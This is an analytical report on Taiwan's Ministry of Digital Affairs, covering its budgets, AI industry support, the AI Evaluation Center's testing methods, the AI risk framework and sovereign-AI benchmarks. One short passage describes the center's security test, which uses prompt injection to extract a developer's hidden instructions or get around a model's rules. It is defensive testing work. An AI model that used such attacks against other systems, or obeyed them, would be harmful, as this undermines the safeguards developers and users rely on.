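# Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and its AI evaluation work

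## What the ministry does and who has led it

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, in Chinese 數位發展部) is the cabinet ministry responsible for digital policy. It opened on 27 August 2022. It promotes the software and digital industry, runs shared systems for government agencies, oversees the cybersecurity of public bodies and plans how to keep communications working during a disaster or an attack. Its role in Taiwan's artificial intelligence policy is smaller than one might expect from its name, because other bodies are responsible for much of the research and some of the funding.

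### Origins and structure

Before 2022, several bodies shared this work. The Ministry of Transportation and Communications set telecoms policy, and the National Communications Commission, the independent regulator of telecoms and broadcasting, assigned radio frequencies. The National Development Council ran digital government and open data. A department of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, handled cybersecurity, while the Ministry of Economic Affairs promoted software and e-commerce. President Tsai Ing-wen promised a dedicated digital ministry in May 2020, at the start of her second term, and the legislature passed the founding law in December 2021. The merger was meant to improve coordination, because a hacked agency or a cut cable could concern three or four of these bodies at once.

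數位發展部's *業務概況報告* (2026), MODA's written report to the legislature in April 2026, describes the ministry's task as joining up telecoms, information, cybersecurity, the internet and broadcasting. MODA took over only part of broadcasting, and the National Communications Commission still licenses and supervises stations.

Six departments do the ministry's own policy work, covering strategy and legislation, backup communications, spectrum and internet resources, digital government, international and civic-technology work, and the use of data. Two agencies sit below them. The Administration for Digital Industries supports software and digital firms and oversees the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC), which tests AI products. The Administration for Cyber Security supervises the defences of government bodies. The National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS), a public research institute under MODA, supplies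 technical expertise. MODA's performance report for 2025, *114年度施政績效報告*, lists 509 staff, down from 547 two years earlier, and reports trouble filling vacancies.

### What lies outside its control

TAIDE is Taiwan's public project to build a Traditional Chinese large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The project belongs to the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet body that funds research, and MODA has no authority over it.

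The council's role has since grown. MODA took over the bill for the AI Basic Act, Taiwan's framework law on AI, in February 2025 and handled it until it passed that December. But in May 2026, after hearing a report from MODA, Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a national AI strategy committee that he would chair and assigned the council, rather than MODA, to draft the first national AI guidelines, according to *#數發部 新聞*, the financial news site 鉅亨網's running list of stories about the ministry.

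MODA also shares the work of spreading AI through industry. Under 數位發展部's *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a plan for 2025 to 2028, the Administration for Digital Industries trains staff, runs competitions and builds common software tools, mostly for firms in the digital economy. Two agencies of the Ministry of Economic Affairs handle the rest. One promotes AI in manufacturing, and the other adapts language models, including TAIDE, to particular industries. MODA is to raise AI use among digital-economy firms from 32.5 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent, while the Ministry of Economic Affairs is to raise it among manufacturers from 12.3 per cent to the same level. MODA put the rate for digital-economy firms at 37 per cent in 2025. If that figure uses the same measure as the baseline, the rate rose 4.5 points in two years and must rise another 13 in the next three to meet the target.

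MODA's remaining role in AI is mostly support: people, tools, data and testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score different models in the same way. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which developers count text. The collection of training text that MODA opened in December 2025 held more than 1.1 billion tokens by April 2026. The ministry also runs an AI platform for civil servants. In November 2026, a MODA department head told legislators that central ministries use about 100 million tokens a year on it, according to 蕃新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026). That is very little for a whole central government, a sign that official use of the platform is still at an early stage.

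### Three ministers

Audrey Tang, a programmer and civic technologist who had spent six years in the cabinet as a minister without portfolio, led MODA from its opening until 20 May 2024. Under Tang, the ministry focused on international work and civil society. In January 2023 it joined the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for proving identity online, to prepare a digital wallet for official credentials. A month later Taiwan became an observer in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The ministry's other main focus was backup communications. The AIEC also dates from Tang's term.

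Huang Yen-nun, a computer scientist, took over as minister on 20 May 2024 and stayed until the end of August 2025. Under Huang, the ministry shifted its focus toward industry and online fraud. It began lending AI chips to firms, won approval for a start-up investment scheme and opened a website where the public can report suspected scams. According to its October report to the legislature (數位發展部, *業務概況報告*, 2025), by June 2025 MODA was presenting its AI policy to business as five tools: computing power, data, talent, marketing and funding.

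On becoming minister on 1 September 2025, Lin Yi-jing set four priorities: the AI industry, cybersecurity, action against fraud, and digital government. Most of this continues Huang's programme, but Lin differs more clearly on method. In September 2026, Lin argued that government need not lead the AI industry with large budgets and should instead create the conditions for private investment, according to 台灣大紀元's *AI發展不能只靠政府 數發部長：民間力量進場* (2026). The ministry's work on evaluating models was a main topic of Lin's visit to Washington that month, when the delegation met OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, as 謝 (2026) reported in *林宜敬率團訪美華府 從AI到資安深化台美數位韌性合作*. Lin was still in office in late November 2026, when 魯 (2026), in *林宜敬受訪奧地利《標準報》 從台灣日均抵禦280萬次網攻籲慎防「養、套、殺」*, described an interview that Lin gave as minister to an Austrian newspaper.

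### A budget in two parts

The annual general budget pays for MODA's salaries and routine programmes. The ministry also receives money from special budgets, which are separate spending bills that the legislature passes for particular purposes, often for several years at a time. The main one has been the Forward-looking Infrastructure programme, which has paid for projects such as disaster-resistant base stations and cybersecurity upgrades in local government. The table gives the figures from MODA's performance report, in millions of New Taiwan dollars.

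| Year | General budget | Special budgets | Total | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,561 | 8,062 | 13,623 | 12,631 |
| 2024 | 7,101 | 7,805 | 14,906 | 15,163 |
| 2025 | 5,822 | 4,690 | 10,512 | 9,874 |

Special budgets supplied 59 per cent of MODA's total funding in 2023 and 45 per cent in 2025. The total fell by NT$4.4 billion between 2024 and 2025, and about 70 per cent of that drop was in special budgets for infrastructure, which were always temporary.

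The opposition parties, which together hold a majority in the legislature, cut the 2025 general budget at the start of that year. MODA halted two of its 44 monitored projects and restarted them only after the legislature passed a supplementary budget in August. The legislature did not pass the 2026 central budget until 14 August 2026, according to 張 (2026), in *監察院無監委仍編1千萬出差費 藍委表態嚴加把關*, so the ministry had no approved budget for more than seven months of that year.

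The Administration for Digital Industries has requested more than NT$6.5 billion for 2027, over NT$1.2 billion more than in 2026. That request alone exceeds the entire ministry's 2025 general budget. The totals do not separate new activity from work that special budgets used to cover.

### Chips and start-up money

Small software firms can seldom afford the specialised processors, usually called GPUs, needed to train AI models. In 2024 MODA set up a shared pool of 40 GPUs, 32 made by NVIDIA and eight by AMD, which firms could apply to use for free. By the end of 2025, according to MODA's April 2026 report, 186 firms had used the pool a total of 242 times and developed 266 models and services. Eighty of those firms had turned the result into a product.

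That last number matters most, because a trained model does little for an industry if nobody sells or uses it. Forty-three per cent is a respectable rate for firms at this stage, but MODA has not shown how many of the 80 would have reached the market anyway by renting computing power from a commercial cloud. Firms had to apply and be chosen, so the users were probably stronger than average to begin with. "Product" covers anything from a hospital system to a chatbot for shops, and there is no figure for sales.

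MODA planned to enlarge the pool to 140 newer GPUs during 2026 and to support more than 300 further uses that year. The late budget probably made that timetable harder to meet. The ministry has also opened a much larger project in which private companies build, own and operate computing centres. Since March 2026 such centres have counted as major public infrastructure, which qualifies them for tax breaks. In July two companies with proposals worth nearly NT$43 billion in total passed the first check of their qualifications, according to *AI算力中心BOO案 首波2業者申請共投資近430億* (2026) by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). In September Lin set a goal of adding the equivalent of more than 10,000 GPUs within a year, Focus Taiwan reported in *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026). The government expected to sign the first contract by the end of 2026, according to 中央社's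 *AI算力BOO案年底可望簽約 國發會將複製模式擴及能源* (2026).

Even a tenth of that capacity would be far larger than the pool, though it would not necessarily replace it. The pool is free and exists for small firms, while the owners of a private centre need a return on their investment and may prefer large customers.

The investment scheme has moved more slowly. In August 2024 the government's National Development Fund set aside NT$10 billion for AI start-ups and other digital firms over ten years, with seven years for investing and three for selling the stakes. MODA first selects private investors, then chooses companies with them, and the scheme invests alongside them. Applications opened on 28 March 2025. By the end of February 2026 MODA had approved 36 co-investors and six investments. The scheme committed about NT$75.56 million to those investments, and private investors committed about NT$300 million.

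The scheme requires private partners, so its ratio of four private dollars to each public one is weak evidence that public money drew in investment that would otherwise have stayed away. The slow pace is a plainer problem. In eleven months of operation, the scheme used about 0.75 per cent of its fund. At that rate, it would invest less than NT$600 million over its seven years, or about 6 per cent of the fund. New funds do start slowly, and caution with public money is better than carelessness. Still, MODA's target for the end of 2026 was only eight approved investments in total, which suggests that it did not expect to speed up soon.

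### Is the ministry worth its money?

Critics of MODA often question its purpose. In June 2026, after Meta suspended large numbers of social media accounts, including those of Taiwanese politicians, Huang Kuo-chang, chairman of the opposition Taiwan People's Party, and Ko Wen-je, its founder, mocked MODA as Meta's customer service centre. Lin answered that one of the party's own legislators had asked the ministry to set up such a centre. The party then cited earlier criticism of MODA by Kuo Kuo-wen, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, and declared a cross-party consensus (周, 2026, *林宜敬發文「民眾黨負責酸」 白營翻出郭國文也批過數發部：朝野共識*).

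Because MODA has "digital" in its name, it attracts complaints about all kinds of online problems, including some it cannot fix. For example, it cannot restore an account that a foreign company has closed. MODA told the legislature in both 2025 and 2026 that public demands on it had grown as concerns changed, and that it had reviewed its priorities to match.

The best evidence that the ministry is useful comes from its work against fraud. MODA scans advertising platforms for likely scams. In the worst week of 2024 it found 77,484 high-risk financial advertisements; in December 2025 the weekly average was about 1,749, a fall of 98 per cent. Advertisements impersonating a known person fell by 94 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the ministry's success, since they compare a single peak week with a monthly average and count advertisements found rather than money stolen. Fraudsters may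 also have moved to private messages, which a scan of advertisements would miss. Even so, the choice of weeks alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

The critics have a stronger case on management. Allegations emerged in June 2026 that staff at NICS, the institute meant to help protect others, had used an internal flaw to access sensitive data without permission. Chen Ching-lung, a Taiwan People's Party legislator, proposed cutting NT$10 million from the institute's subsidy. MODA admitted management failings and promised a review by the end of that month, according to 中央社's *資安院內部駭侵案 數發部承認管理疏失6月底檢討* (2026).

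Besides cutting a ministry's budget, legislators can freeze part of what they have approved until the ministry explains itself in writing. On 2 December 2026, with four weeks left in the year, the transport committee accepted 14 such explanations from MODA about its 2026 funds and passed them to the full legislature, according to 蕃新聞's *交通部預算審查完畢 美規車檢測案保留二輪* (2026).

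## How the AI Evaluation Center tests products

MODA set up the AIEC so that firms and agencies could check an AI product without relying on its seller. The center opened on 6 December 2023 with an event at the National Taipei University of Technology. The TAIDE team, Meta and Microsoft attended, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). MODA planned to begin with language models and to add certification bodies and testing laboratories during 2024.

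The centre tested TAIDE first, as a pilot, and Tang invited foreign developers to follow. MODA's *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, a transcript from spring 2024, records Tang's offer to staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer would give the centre access to a model, ideally before release, and would learn whether each new version had improved or got worse. The centre would share only a sample of its questions, which makes it harder to train a model to the test. Tang said that the centre could test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without permission, but that it preferred an agreement.

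Meta's representative asked whether Taiwan would write its own standards or work with other countries. Tang answered that the accuracy test was largely domestic, while the other criteria would follow international work, especially that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Who sets the rules, who tests and who certifies

The AIEC consists of a committee that sets testing policy and a technical group that reviews the tests. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a public research body, and NICS supply much of the expertise.

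Under the centre's founding guidelines, a testing laboratory runs the tests when a developer applies. A certification body then judges the written evidence, and an accreditation body confirms that the laboratory and the certification body are competent. In an engineer's blog post, *Day 15：台灣 AI 治理制度地圖*, 熊熊工程師 (2026) compares this to car safety, where one organisation inspects the vehicle, a vehicle that passes gets a licence plate, and a higher authority vouches for the inspectors. The post also lists the Taiwan Accreditation Foundation, which accredits laboratories in other fields.

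A test report is therefore not a certificate. The guidelines also let a certification body use evidence from the developer instead of a report from an accredited laboratory. This lowers costs but weakens the independence that is the main reason for having a third party.

### The draft guidelines of March 2024

The Administration for Digital Industries issued the draft guidelines, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, three months after the launch. MODA's April 2026 account of the centre doesn't mention a final version. The draft is still the fullest description of the tests, although the centre may have changed them since.

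Compliance with the draft is voluntary. It covers the information, telecoms, broadcasting, cybersecurity and internet industries, all of which MODA oversees. It takes four risk levels from the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when MODA drew on it.

| Risk level | Examples | What MODA advises |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, mass biometric policing | Do not use |
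| High | Hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, critical infrastructure | Test |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfake generators, emotion recognition | The firm decides whether to test, and warns users of possible harm |
| Low | Video games, spam filters | The firm manages the risk itself |

The risk levels fit the five industries poorly. Schools, banks and border officials make most of the high-risk decisions on the list, and other ministries regulate them. The document is voluntary and can't prohibit anything, so any ban on the top level has to come from a law.

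The draft then defines ten criteria for trustworthy AI. Tang said that the ministry had combined lists from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization, the EU and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Five of the ten have definitions but no automated test:

- Safety: a failure of the system does not harm people, property or the environment.
- Explainability: people can trace why an input led to an output.
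- Resilience: the system adapts to new conditions and needs.
- Transparency: users know enough about its purpose, data and design to avoid relying on it wrongly.
- Accountability: someone answers for what it does.

The criteria come with about 90 recommendations on management. For example, MODA advises firms to separate the staff who develop a product from those who test it, to protect whistleblowers and to retire any system whose risks they cannot control.

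### What the five automated tests ask

The centre has automated tests for accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness, though the first version worked only on language models. The tester connects the product to the centre's software and selects the tests, the risk level and the field of use. The developer also provides the model's settings, such as its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, so that the centre tests the configuration customers will use.

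The accuracy test checks vocabulary. In one version, the model translates an English sentence into Traditional Chinese, and the software checks for the term used in Taiwan. Tang's example was "potato", which should become 馬鈴薯. A model that answers 土豆, the usual word in mainland China, fails, since many people in Taiwan would take that word to mean peanuts. But the guidelines define accuracy as closeness to the true result, and a model could use Taiwan's vocabulary correctly and still get the law, the date or the dosage wrong.

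The center tests reliability in three ways. In the first test, the model reads a short text built around chosen terms and has to list them as keywords. In the second, it writes a text based on a term and then has to extract that term. In the third, it translates a short sentence containing a wrong or misplaced character, and the translation should still contain the intended term. In all three, a missing keyword counts as a failure. The guidelines define reliability as steady performance under noise and unexpected input, and only the third test comes close to measuring that.

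To test security, the tester uses prompt injection, meaning text written to override a model's instructions. Some attacks are meant to extract the developer's hidden instructions, and others to get around the model's rules. The model fails if either kind succeeds.

The privacy test looks for identity card numbers, landline and mobile numbers, and credit card numbers. If an answer contains text in one of those formats, software or a human reviewer marks a failure. This method is quick, but it can flag a number that the model invented. It can also miss a real person's medical history, which has no fixed format, even though the guidelines' definition of privacy includes physical health.

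The fairness test changes one personal characteristic in a question and compares the answers, and the model fails if they differ. The draft lists 16 characteristics, including race, age, sex, nationality, place of residence, religion, politics, pregnancy and disability.

In a hypothetical example, not taken from the centre's question set, a tester describes a 35-year-old woman who has worked as an accountant for ten years and wants to lead a team of five. The tester asks the model to rate her suitability from 1 to 10, then repeats the question with only the candidate's sex changed. The model passes if it rates both candidates 8, but fails if it rates the woman 6 and the man 8. The tester could also change a birthplace from Tainan to Hanoi, although birthplace is not on the draft's list.

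Comparing one pair of answers proves little, because at most temperature settings a model may rate the same woman 7 and then 8. A careful tester would ask each question perhaps 100 times and compare the averages. A difference between 7.1 and 7.2 is probably chance, but one between 6.3 and 7.8 is not. The draft does not specify how many times to repeat each question or how large a gap is acceptable. It also has no rule for justified differences, such as cancer screening advice that depends on the patient's sex.

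### How much the tests cover

MODA recommends these tests only for language models in the high-risk class, but it puts chatbots, the most common product built on language models, in the limited-risk class. The draft lets firms decide whether to test them. The ministry has a reason for this, since risk depends heavily on use. A chatbot that suggests recipes needs less scrutiny than the same model sorting job applications. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and people ask ordinary chatbots about medicines, debts and legal disputes.

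The lack of a pass mark is a bigger problem. The software reports how often a model answered correctly, but the draft has no rule for whether 70 per cent is enough, or whether one leaked card number outweighs a perfect vocabulary score. In October 2025 APMIC, a Taiwanese AI company, announced that its model ACE-1-24B had passed the centre's trustworthiness test, according to mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*. Either the centre had adopted a threshold by then or the company was using "passed" loosely. The announcement contained no scores, so a buyer could not tell how well the model had done.

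Tang claimed that the centre tested a broader range of AI risks than its counterparts abroad, and named all ten criteria. That is a defensible description of the centre's aims, but it overstated the tests in 2024, when only five criteria had automated tests and several of those were narrow. Tang had told the foreign companies that some criteria needed expert review or public input, and MODA was holding citizens' assemblies partly for that purpose. The ten criteria also leave out some serious risks. None directly covers whether a model can help someone obtain a dangerous substance, or whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) exceeds its permissions. MODA listed both dangers in 2026.

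There were good reasons to start with voluntary tests. MODA had no AI law to enforce in 2024, and its methods were new. A compulsory test that mistook an invented phone number for a leak would have punished firms for the tester's error. The centre also wanted access to foreign models before release, which companies could have refused. In return, it offered them a test of Taiwanese usage that they could not easily get elsewhere. The drawback is that firms with weak products can stay away, which matters more as AI spreads. After more than two years of testing, inexperience is no longer much of an excuse for having no public pass mark.

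### What the centre has delivered

By the end of 2025, the AIEC had tested 90 products and models submitted by firms, according to MODA's April 2026 report to the legislature. MODA describes these as tested, not certified. The AIEC had also, on its own initiative, tested 77 open language models from major international developers, partly with questions about Taiwan's society and values.

The centre tested 90 products in two years, a modest number compared with the 266 models and services from MODA's free GPU pool. Even if all 90 had come from that pool, about two-thirds of its output would have gone untested. MODA could close much of this gap by making testing a condition of free computing power.

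The target for 2026 is a cumulative total of 145 open language models, from Taiwan and abroad. If MODA counts them as it counted the 77, the centre has to test 68 more in one year. The ministry set no matching target for submitted products. This suggests the centre is moving from checking individual firms' products towards publishing comparisons that help firms choose a model. Comparisons are easier to produce, and they reach firms that would never submit a product. But they reveal little about a finished product, where the developer's data, instructions and safeguards matter as much as the underlying model.

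Accreditation has moved more slowly for AI than for chips. MODA helped industry set up Taiwan's first chip security laboratory and certification body, with an application to the Taiwan Accreditation Foundation. In its account of the AIEC, MODA mentions neither a comparable step nor any fees.

The ministry has also not reported results for images or sound. In 2024, Tang planned to begin with language models and image classification, add object detection the next year, and then move to audio, video and models that combine several media. Timmy Lin, speaking for the centre, said similar tests were under development. The April report covers the evaluation of language models in some detail but includes no tests for agents, although it also describes MODA's plans to help Taiwanese software firms export agents.

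The centre's foreign partnerships look more promising. It is working with LNE, France's national testing laboratory, to study how well models understand dialects and proverbs, and the two plan to publish the results together. It also plans to try out UL 3115, an AI certification scheme from the American company UL Solutions, with firms in Taiwan. If the trial succeeds, Taiwanese exporters could get a certificate that foreign buyers recognise, since those buyers may not recognise a report from the AIEC alone.

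### The AI Basic Act and the risk framework

The AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026. MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* lists the Act's seven principles for government: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, cybersecurity and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. The centre's ten criteria match most of these, but not sustainable development or human autonomy.

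MODA's main task under the act, set out in Article 16, is to write a risk classification framework. Other ministries then use the framework to make rules for the industries they regulate. The legislature also passed a resolution calling for assessments, within three months, of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender equality. MODA prepared these with other ministries and told legislators in April that they were complete. The Central News Agency reported in July that experts ranked deepfakes among the top three risks in all three assessments. In the human rights assessment, MODA described its findings as a preliminary stocktaking and stressed that existing privacy and employment laws still apply when a decision involves AI.

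MODA sent the draft framework to the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, in March 2026, according to MODA's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*. The ministry told the legislature that it would publish the text once the cabinet had approved it. 中央社 reported that the ministry published version 1.0 on 7 July with immediate effect, so the cabinet had presumably approved it by then.

The framework has four steps. Each ministry lists how its industries use AI, or soon will, and compares each use with a table of 20 risks. Eight of the risks arise from a system's design, six from how people use it and six from its effects on society and the environment. The ministry then classifies a use as high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. Finally, the ministry checks whether existing rules are enough and fills any gaps.

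A hospital chatbot that advises patients whether they need emergency care, another hypothetical example, might count as limited-risk under the 2024 guidelines because it is a chatbot. Under the framework, the health ministry would consider the risks of misleading information and overreliance on AI. MODA's examples of serious harm include automated medical decisions that delay emergency treatment, so the chatbot would probably be high-risk. Its operator would then have to display warnings, and the ministry would have to settle who is liable and set up a system of redress, compensation or insurance.

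Ministries have to judge the danger before they consider safeguards, so an operator can't escape the high-risk class by promising that a nurse will check every answer. This also makes it easy for a system to be classed as high-risk, because almost any widely used system could cause serious harm in some circumstances. Ministries may decide that it is too early to tell, in which case they have to monitor the use and assess it again later.

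The framework has no equivalent of the four levels in the 2024 guidelines. According to another engineer's blog post, *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026), MODA deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu has stressed that Taiwan classifies types of risk rather than grading them as the EU does. But the framework still singles out high-risk uses and attaches legal duties to them, so the difference is smaller than Hou's description suggests.

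*MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, a summary by Tseng and Cheng for the law firm Lee and Li, notes that the framework places no direct obligations on private companies and does not cover military AI. Binding rules have to come from each ministry, and MODA set no deadline for them. A ministry may choose to require an audit by a recognised third party, but the framework does not name the AIEC. MODA has offered the centre's advice and testing to other ministries, with plans for tools on children's safety, gender equality and human rights. Without a rule that requires testing, the centre still depends on ministries and firms choosing to use it.

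### TryAI

The centre has a firmer role in the government's own use of AI. According to MODA's *Government AI Trial Platform (TryAI)*, the AIEC evaluates every model on TryAI, a MODA platform where central government bodies can test models and tools before they buy. The platform offers more than 30 language models, including Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and TAIDE, and about 20 ready-made tools for work such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. MODA does not allow models from China.

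Each agency receives 100 accounts and a limited allowance of tokens. It can buy more through a government-wide purchasing contract, or earn more by sharing a successful project. Taiwanese software firms can also list tools for officials to try for free. This is a sensible way to buy software whose value depends heavily on the task, and it gives small suppliers access to agencies that might otherwise choose a familiar company.

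More than 30 agencies were using TryAI within months of its launch. According to MODA, the Ministry of Health and Welfare built a tool that cut the time needed to prepare meeting minutes from 30–40 hours to six. This may be a best-case example, and MODA did not report whether the minutes were as accurate as before. It also has not published the score a model needs to be admitted to the platform.

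## Testing and training AI for knowledge of Taiwan

The AIEC's vocabulary test checks whether a language model writes 土豆 for "potato". A model that makes this mistake has probably learned much of its Chinese from mainland text. The error itself does little harm, but MODA is more concerned that the same text also covers China's laws, institutions and political claims, which a model can repeat in perfect Traditional Chinese.

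ChatGPT and other leading models learn their Chinese mainly from simplified-character pages on the mainland internet, according to TechNews's *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026), a summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia. In late 2024 the National Science and Technology Council estimated that simplified Chinese made up at most 2 per cent of the training data for OpenAI's models, and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1 per cent. The estimate appears in *調查報告* (2025) by the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates official failings.

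By the same figures, about 98 per cent of the data is not Chinese. Chien Lee-feng, an industry adviser to the cabinet, warned a government committee that ChatGPT's Chinese answers draw on English content and would gradually Americanise their readers. MODA concentrates on China because China claims Taiwan as its territory. But a model free of Beijing's views could still contain very little information about Taiwan's courts or schools.

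Models built in Taiwan can have the problem too. In October 2023, Academia Sinica, the national research academy, faced a public controversy over a test model trained on Chinese datasets and took the model offline.

### Law, viewpoint and control

Lin explained MODA's idea of sovereign AI at a press conference on 2 September 2026, according to 邱 in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*. Lin said that a model has to follow the law of the country where its servers are located, and that it usually carries the outlook and ideology of the country that trained it. Lin argued that most governments therefore want a sovereign AI of their own.

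One part can be present without the other. A Chinese model on a server in Taipei is subject to Taiwan's law but keeps what it learned in training. An American model may have an outlook that suits Taiwan better, but its servers and the company that runs them are under US jurisdiction.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department exposed a gap in the legal half of this definition when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most advanced models until the company had an export licence. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the restriction lasted until 30 June. Servers in Taiwan would probably not have helped, because the order covered foreign users wherever they were. In *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, Taiwanese commentator iamhlb (2026) concluded that Taiwan also needs a third kind of sovereignty, over capability, which means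 it should be able to hold a model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), modify the model, test it and replace it if the supply stops.

### What the three measures ask

Since October 2025, the AIEC has published monthly results for language models on three measures. Two use questions from the last five years of the General Scholastic Ability Test, the university entrance exam Taiwanese students take near the end of high school. The Chinese paper tests command of the language, and the social studies paper tests knowledge of Taiwan's society.

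Exam questions are useful because teachers and examiners wrote them for another purpose, they have official answers, and nobody can accuse MODA of choosing them to suit a particular company. But the Chinese exam includes classical texts that students in China also read, so a model trained on mainland text can do well on part of it. A good score in social studies also doesn't show that a model can answer practical questions, such as how a tenant in Taichung can recover a deposit.

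MODA says the third measure, the Taiwan values indicator, rests on positions with a certain degree of consensus in Taiwanese society. According to iamhlb, Lin has used questions about Taiwan's armed forces and China's, about Yushan and Mount Everest, and about media scrutiny and government propaganda to show how training data shapes a model's view of Taiwan. If someone asks in Chinese for "our country's highest mountain", the expected answer is presumably Yushan, the highest peak in Taiwan. A model that assumes its user is in China would answer Everest, which stands on China's border with Nepal.

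According to Lin, some American models gave Chinese answers to questions of this kind in the AIEC's tests. This is the best evidence for MODA's basic argument, because the companies that made those models had no reason to promote Beijing's position. The most likely explanation, which Lin also gave, is the large share of mainland text in the models' Chinese-language training data.

### Rankings without scores

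Taiwan News reported that the AIEC had assessed 163 language models on the three measures by 29 July 2026. That exceeds the ministry's year-end target of 145, but the target covers only open models and the 163 may include closed ones.

APMIC announced that its model ACE-1 ranked among the top five overall and first on Taiwan values in the results of 6 May 2026, as Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*. MODA presented further results at the September press conference and said that local models for law, finance, education and medicine performed rather well on Taiwan values. Its press release gave no scores for American, Chinese or Taiwanese models, and the coverage of the May round repeated APMIC's ranks.

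More information is available about foreign models in an earlier round, but the source is weak. 総合編集組's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026) describes a test of 42 models in which OpenAI's GPT-5 led on reasoning and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on Taiwan values. Among small models, TAIDE beat Google's Gemma. Some Chinese models also did reasonably well, which the guide attributes to distillation, meaning training on other models' output. The guide gives no scores either, and it dates this round to 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

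Ranks alone can mislead because they don't show how far apart the models scored. If a model answers 90 per cent of a 200-question test correctly, the margin of error is about four points either way. Five models that score within two points of each other might be ranked differently on another set of questions. A buyer choosing a model for a school or a bank needs to know whether the top model leads by one point or 20.

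### How far to trust the tests

Models can easily memorise exams whose questions and answers are public. Collections such as Hugging Face's *taiwan exams* provide Taiwanese exam questions in machine-readable form, and a model trained on them may recall an answer without understanding it. The AIEC can keep most of its product-test questions private, but it cannot do the same for an exam that tens of thousands of students have already taken.

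The centre could easily check for memorisation by breaking the scores down by year. If a model whose training ended in autumn 2025 scores 94 per cent on the 2022 to 2025 papers and 81 per cent on the 2026 paper, it probably memorised some of the older questions. The newer paper might be harder, so the centre would also have to compare the drop with that of other models. Memorisation doesn't necessarily favour Taiwanese firms, since the large foreign developers collect far more of the web.

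The Taiwan values indicator has a different weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as consensus. Few people in Taiwan would object to a model that names Yushan or supports a free press, but the parties disagree about the country's name, history and future relations with China. If the AIEC leaves such questions out, the indicator mostly measures knowledge of basic facts and support for democracy. If it includes them, a government ministry is grading models on whether they agree with one side of a domestic dispute.

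MODA has not explained how it established the consensus. It could publish the positions with opinion polls that support them, or put disputed ones to citizens' assemblies like those it held under Tang. Other organisations can also write their own tests. In its sponsored article *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？* ("Is AI Taiwanese enough, and who decides?", 2026), the Taiwanese AI company iKala promotes TMMLU+, a benchmark covering 66 local subject areas. iKala has a commercial interest too, but a model that does well on two tests from different authors is a safer choice than one that does well on only one. iamhlb recommends making the questions harder to evade by rewording them, asking them in several languages and adding hostile prompts.

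The agency that oversees the AIEC is also responsible for promoting Taiwan's software firms, which creates a conflict of interest. Lin said in September that one purpose of sovereign AI is to help local firms turn their software into products and export it. APMIC, for example, trains models on MODA's text collection. The AIEC ranks those models, and an APMIC executive spoke at the press conference where MODA presented the results.

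None of this shows that the centre favours anyone, and Gemini's first place on Taiwan values in the earlier round is evidence that it doesn't. Still, a ministry that wants local firms to succeed has a reason to choose measures on which they do well, even if it never alters a score. A university or a foreign partner such as LNE, the French laboratory already working with the centre, could reduce suspicion by rerunning the tests.

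MODA replies that it uses a scientific method and that other ministries will supply laws, rules and professional knowledge for future tests. The firms at the press conference, including APMIC and the research institute of the electronics manufacturer Hon Hai, answered that outside testing helps developers find weaknesses and helps customers pick a model for a particular job. These are good reasons to have the tests, but they do not address who should run them.

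### The shortage that the Control Yuan found

When tests show that a model knows little about Taiwan, only training can fix the gap. The Control Yuan examined how the government supplied text for this training and found both MODA and the cabinet at fault. TAIDE's project team had negotiated agency by agency and obtained just 58 datasets from the public sector, 45 of them ordinary datasets and 13 from official periodicals. Only two of the 58 were complete on the government's open data platform: a finance ministry glossary and a list of tourist sights in Tainan.

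The platform already had more than 50,000 datasets, but most were tables and lists of figures, which can supply a bus app but are nearly useless for teaching a model to write. Agency websites had more prose, but the rights to reuse it were unclear. Of 186 government websites, four had given up copyright completely so that anyone could copy their text. Three of the four belonged to MODA and its two agencies, and the fourth to Yunlin County.

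MODA said in its defence that the platform exists to list open data for everyone, and that it does not collect or clean data for particular users. It added that it had offered TAIDE about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023. TAIDE used none of them, and MODA did not know what had happened to its offer. The defence has some merit, since the open data rules were written when the aim was transparency. But MODA's founding law made it responsible for data governance, and the ministry could have asked TAIDE why the datasets were not useful.

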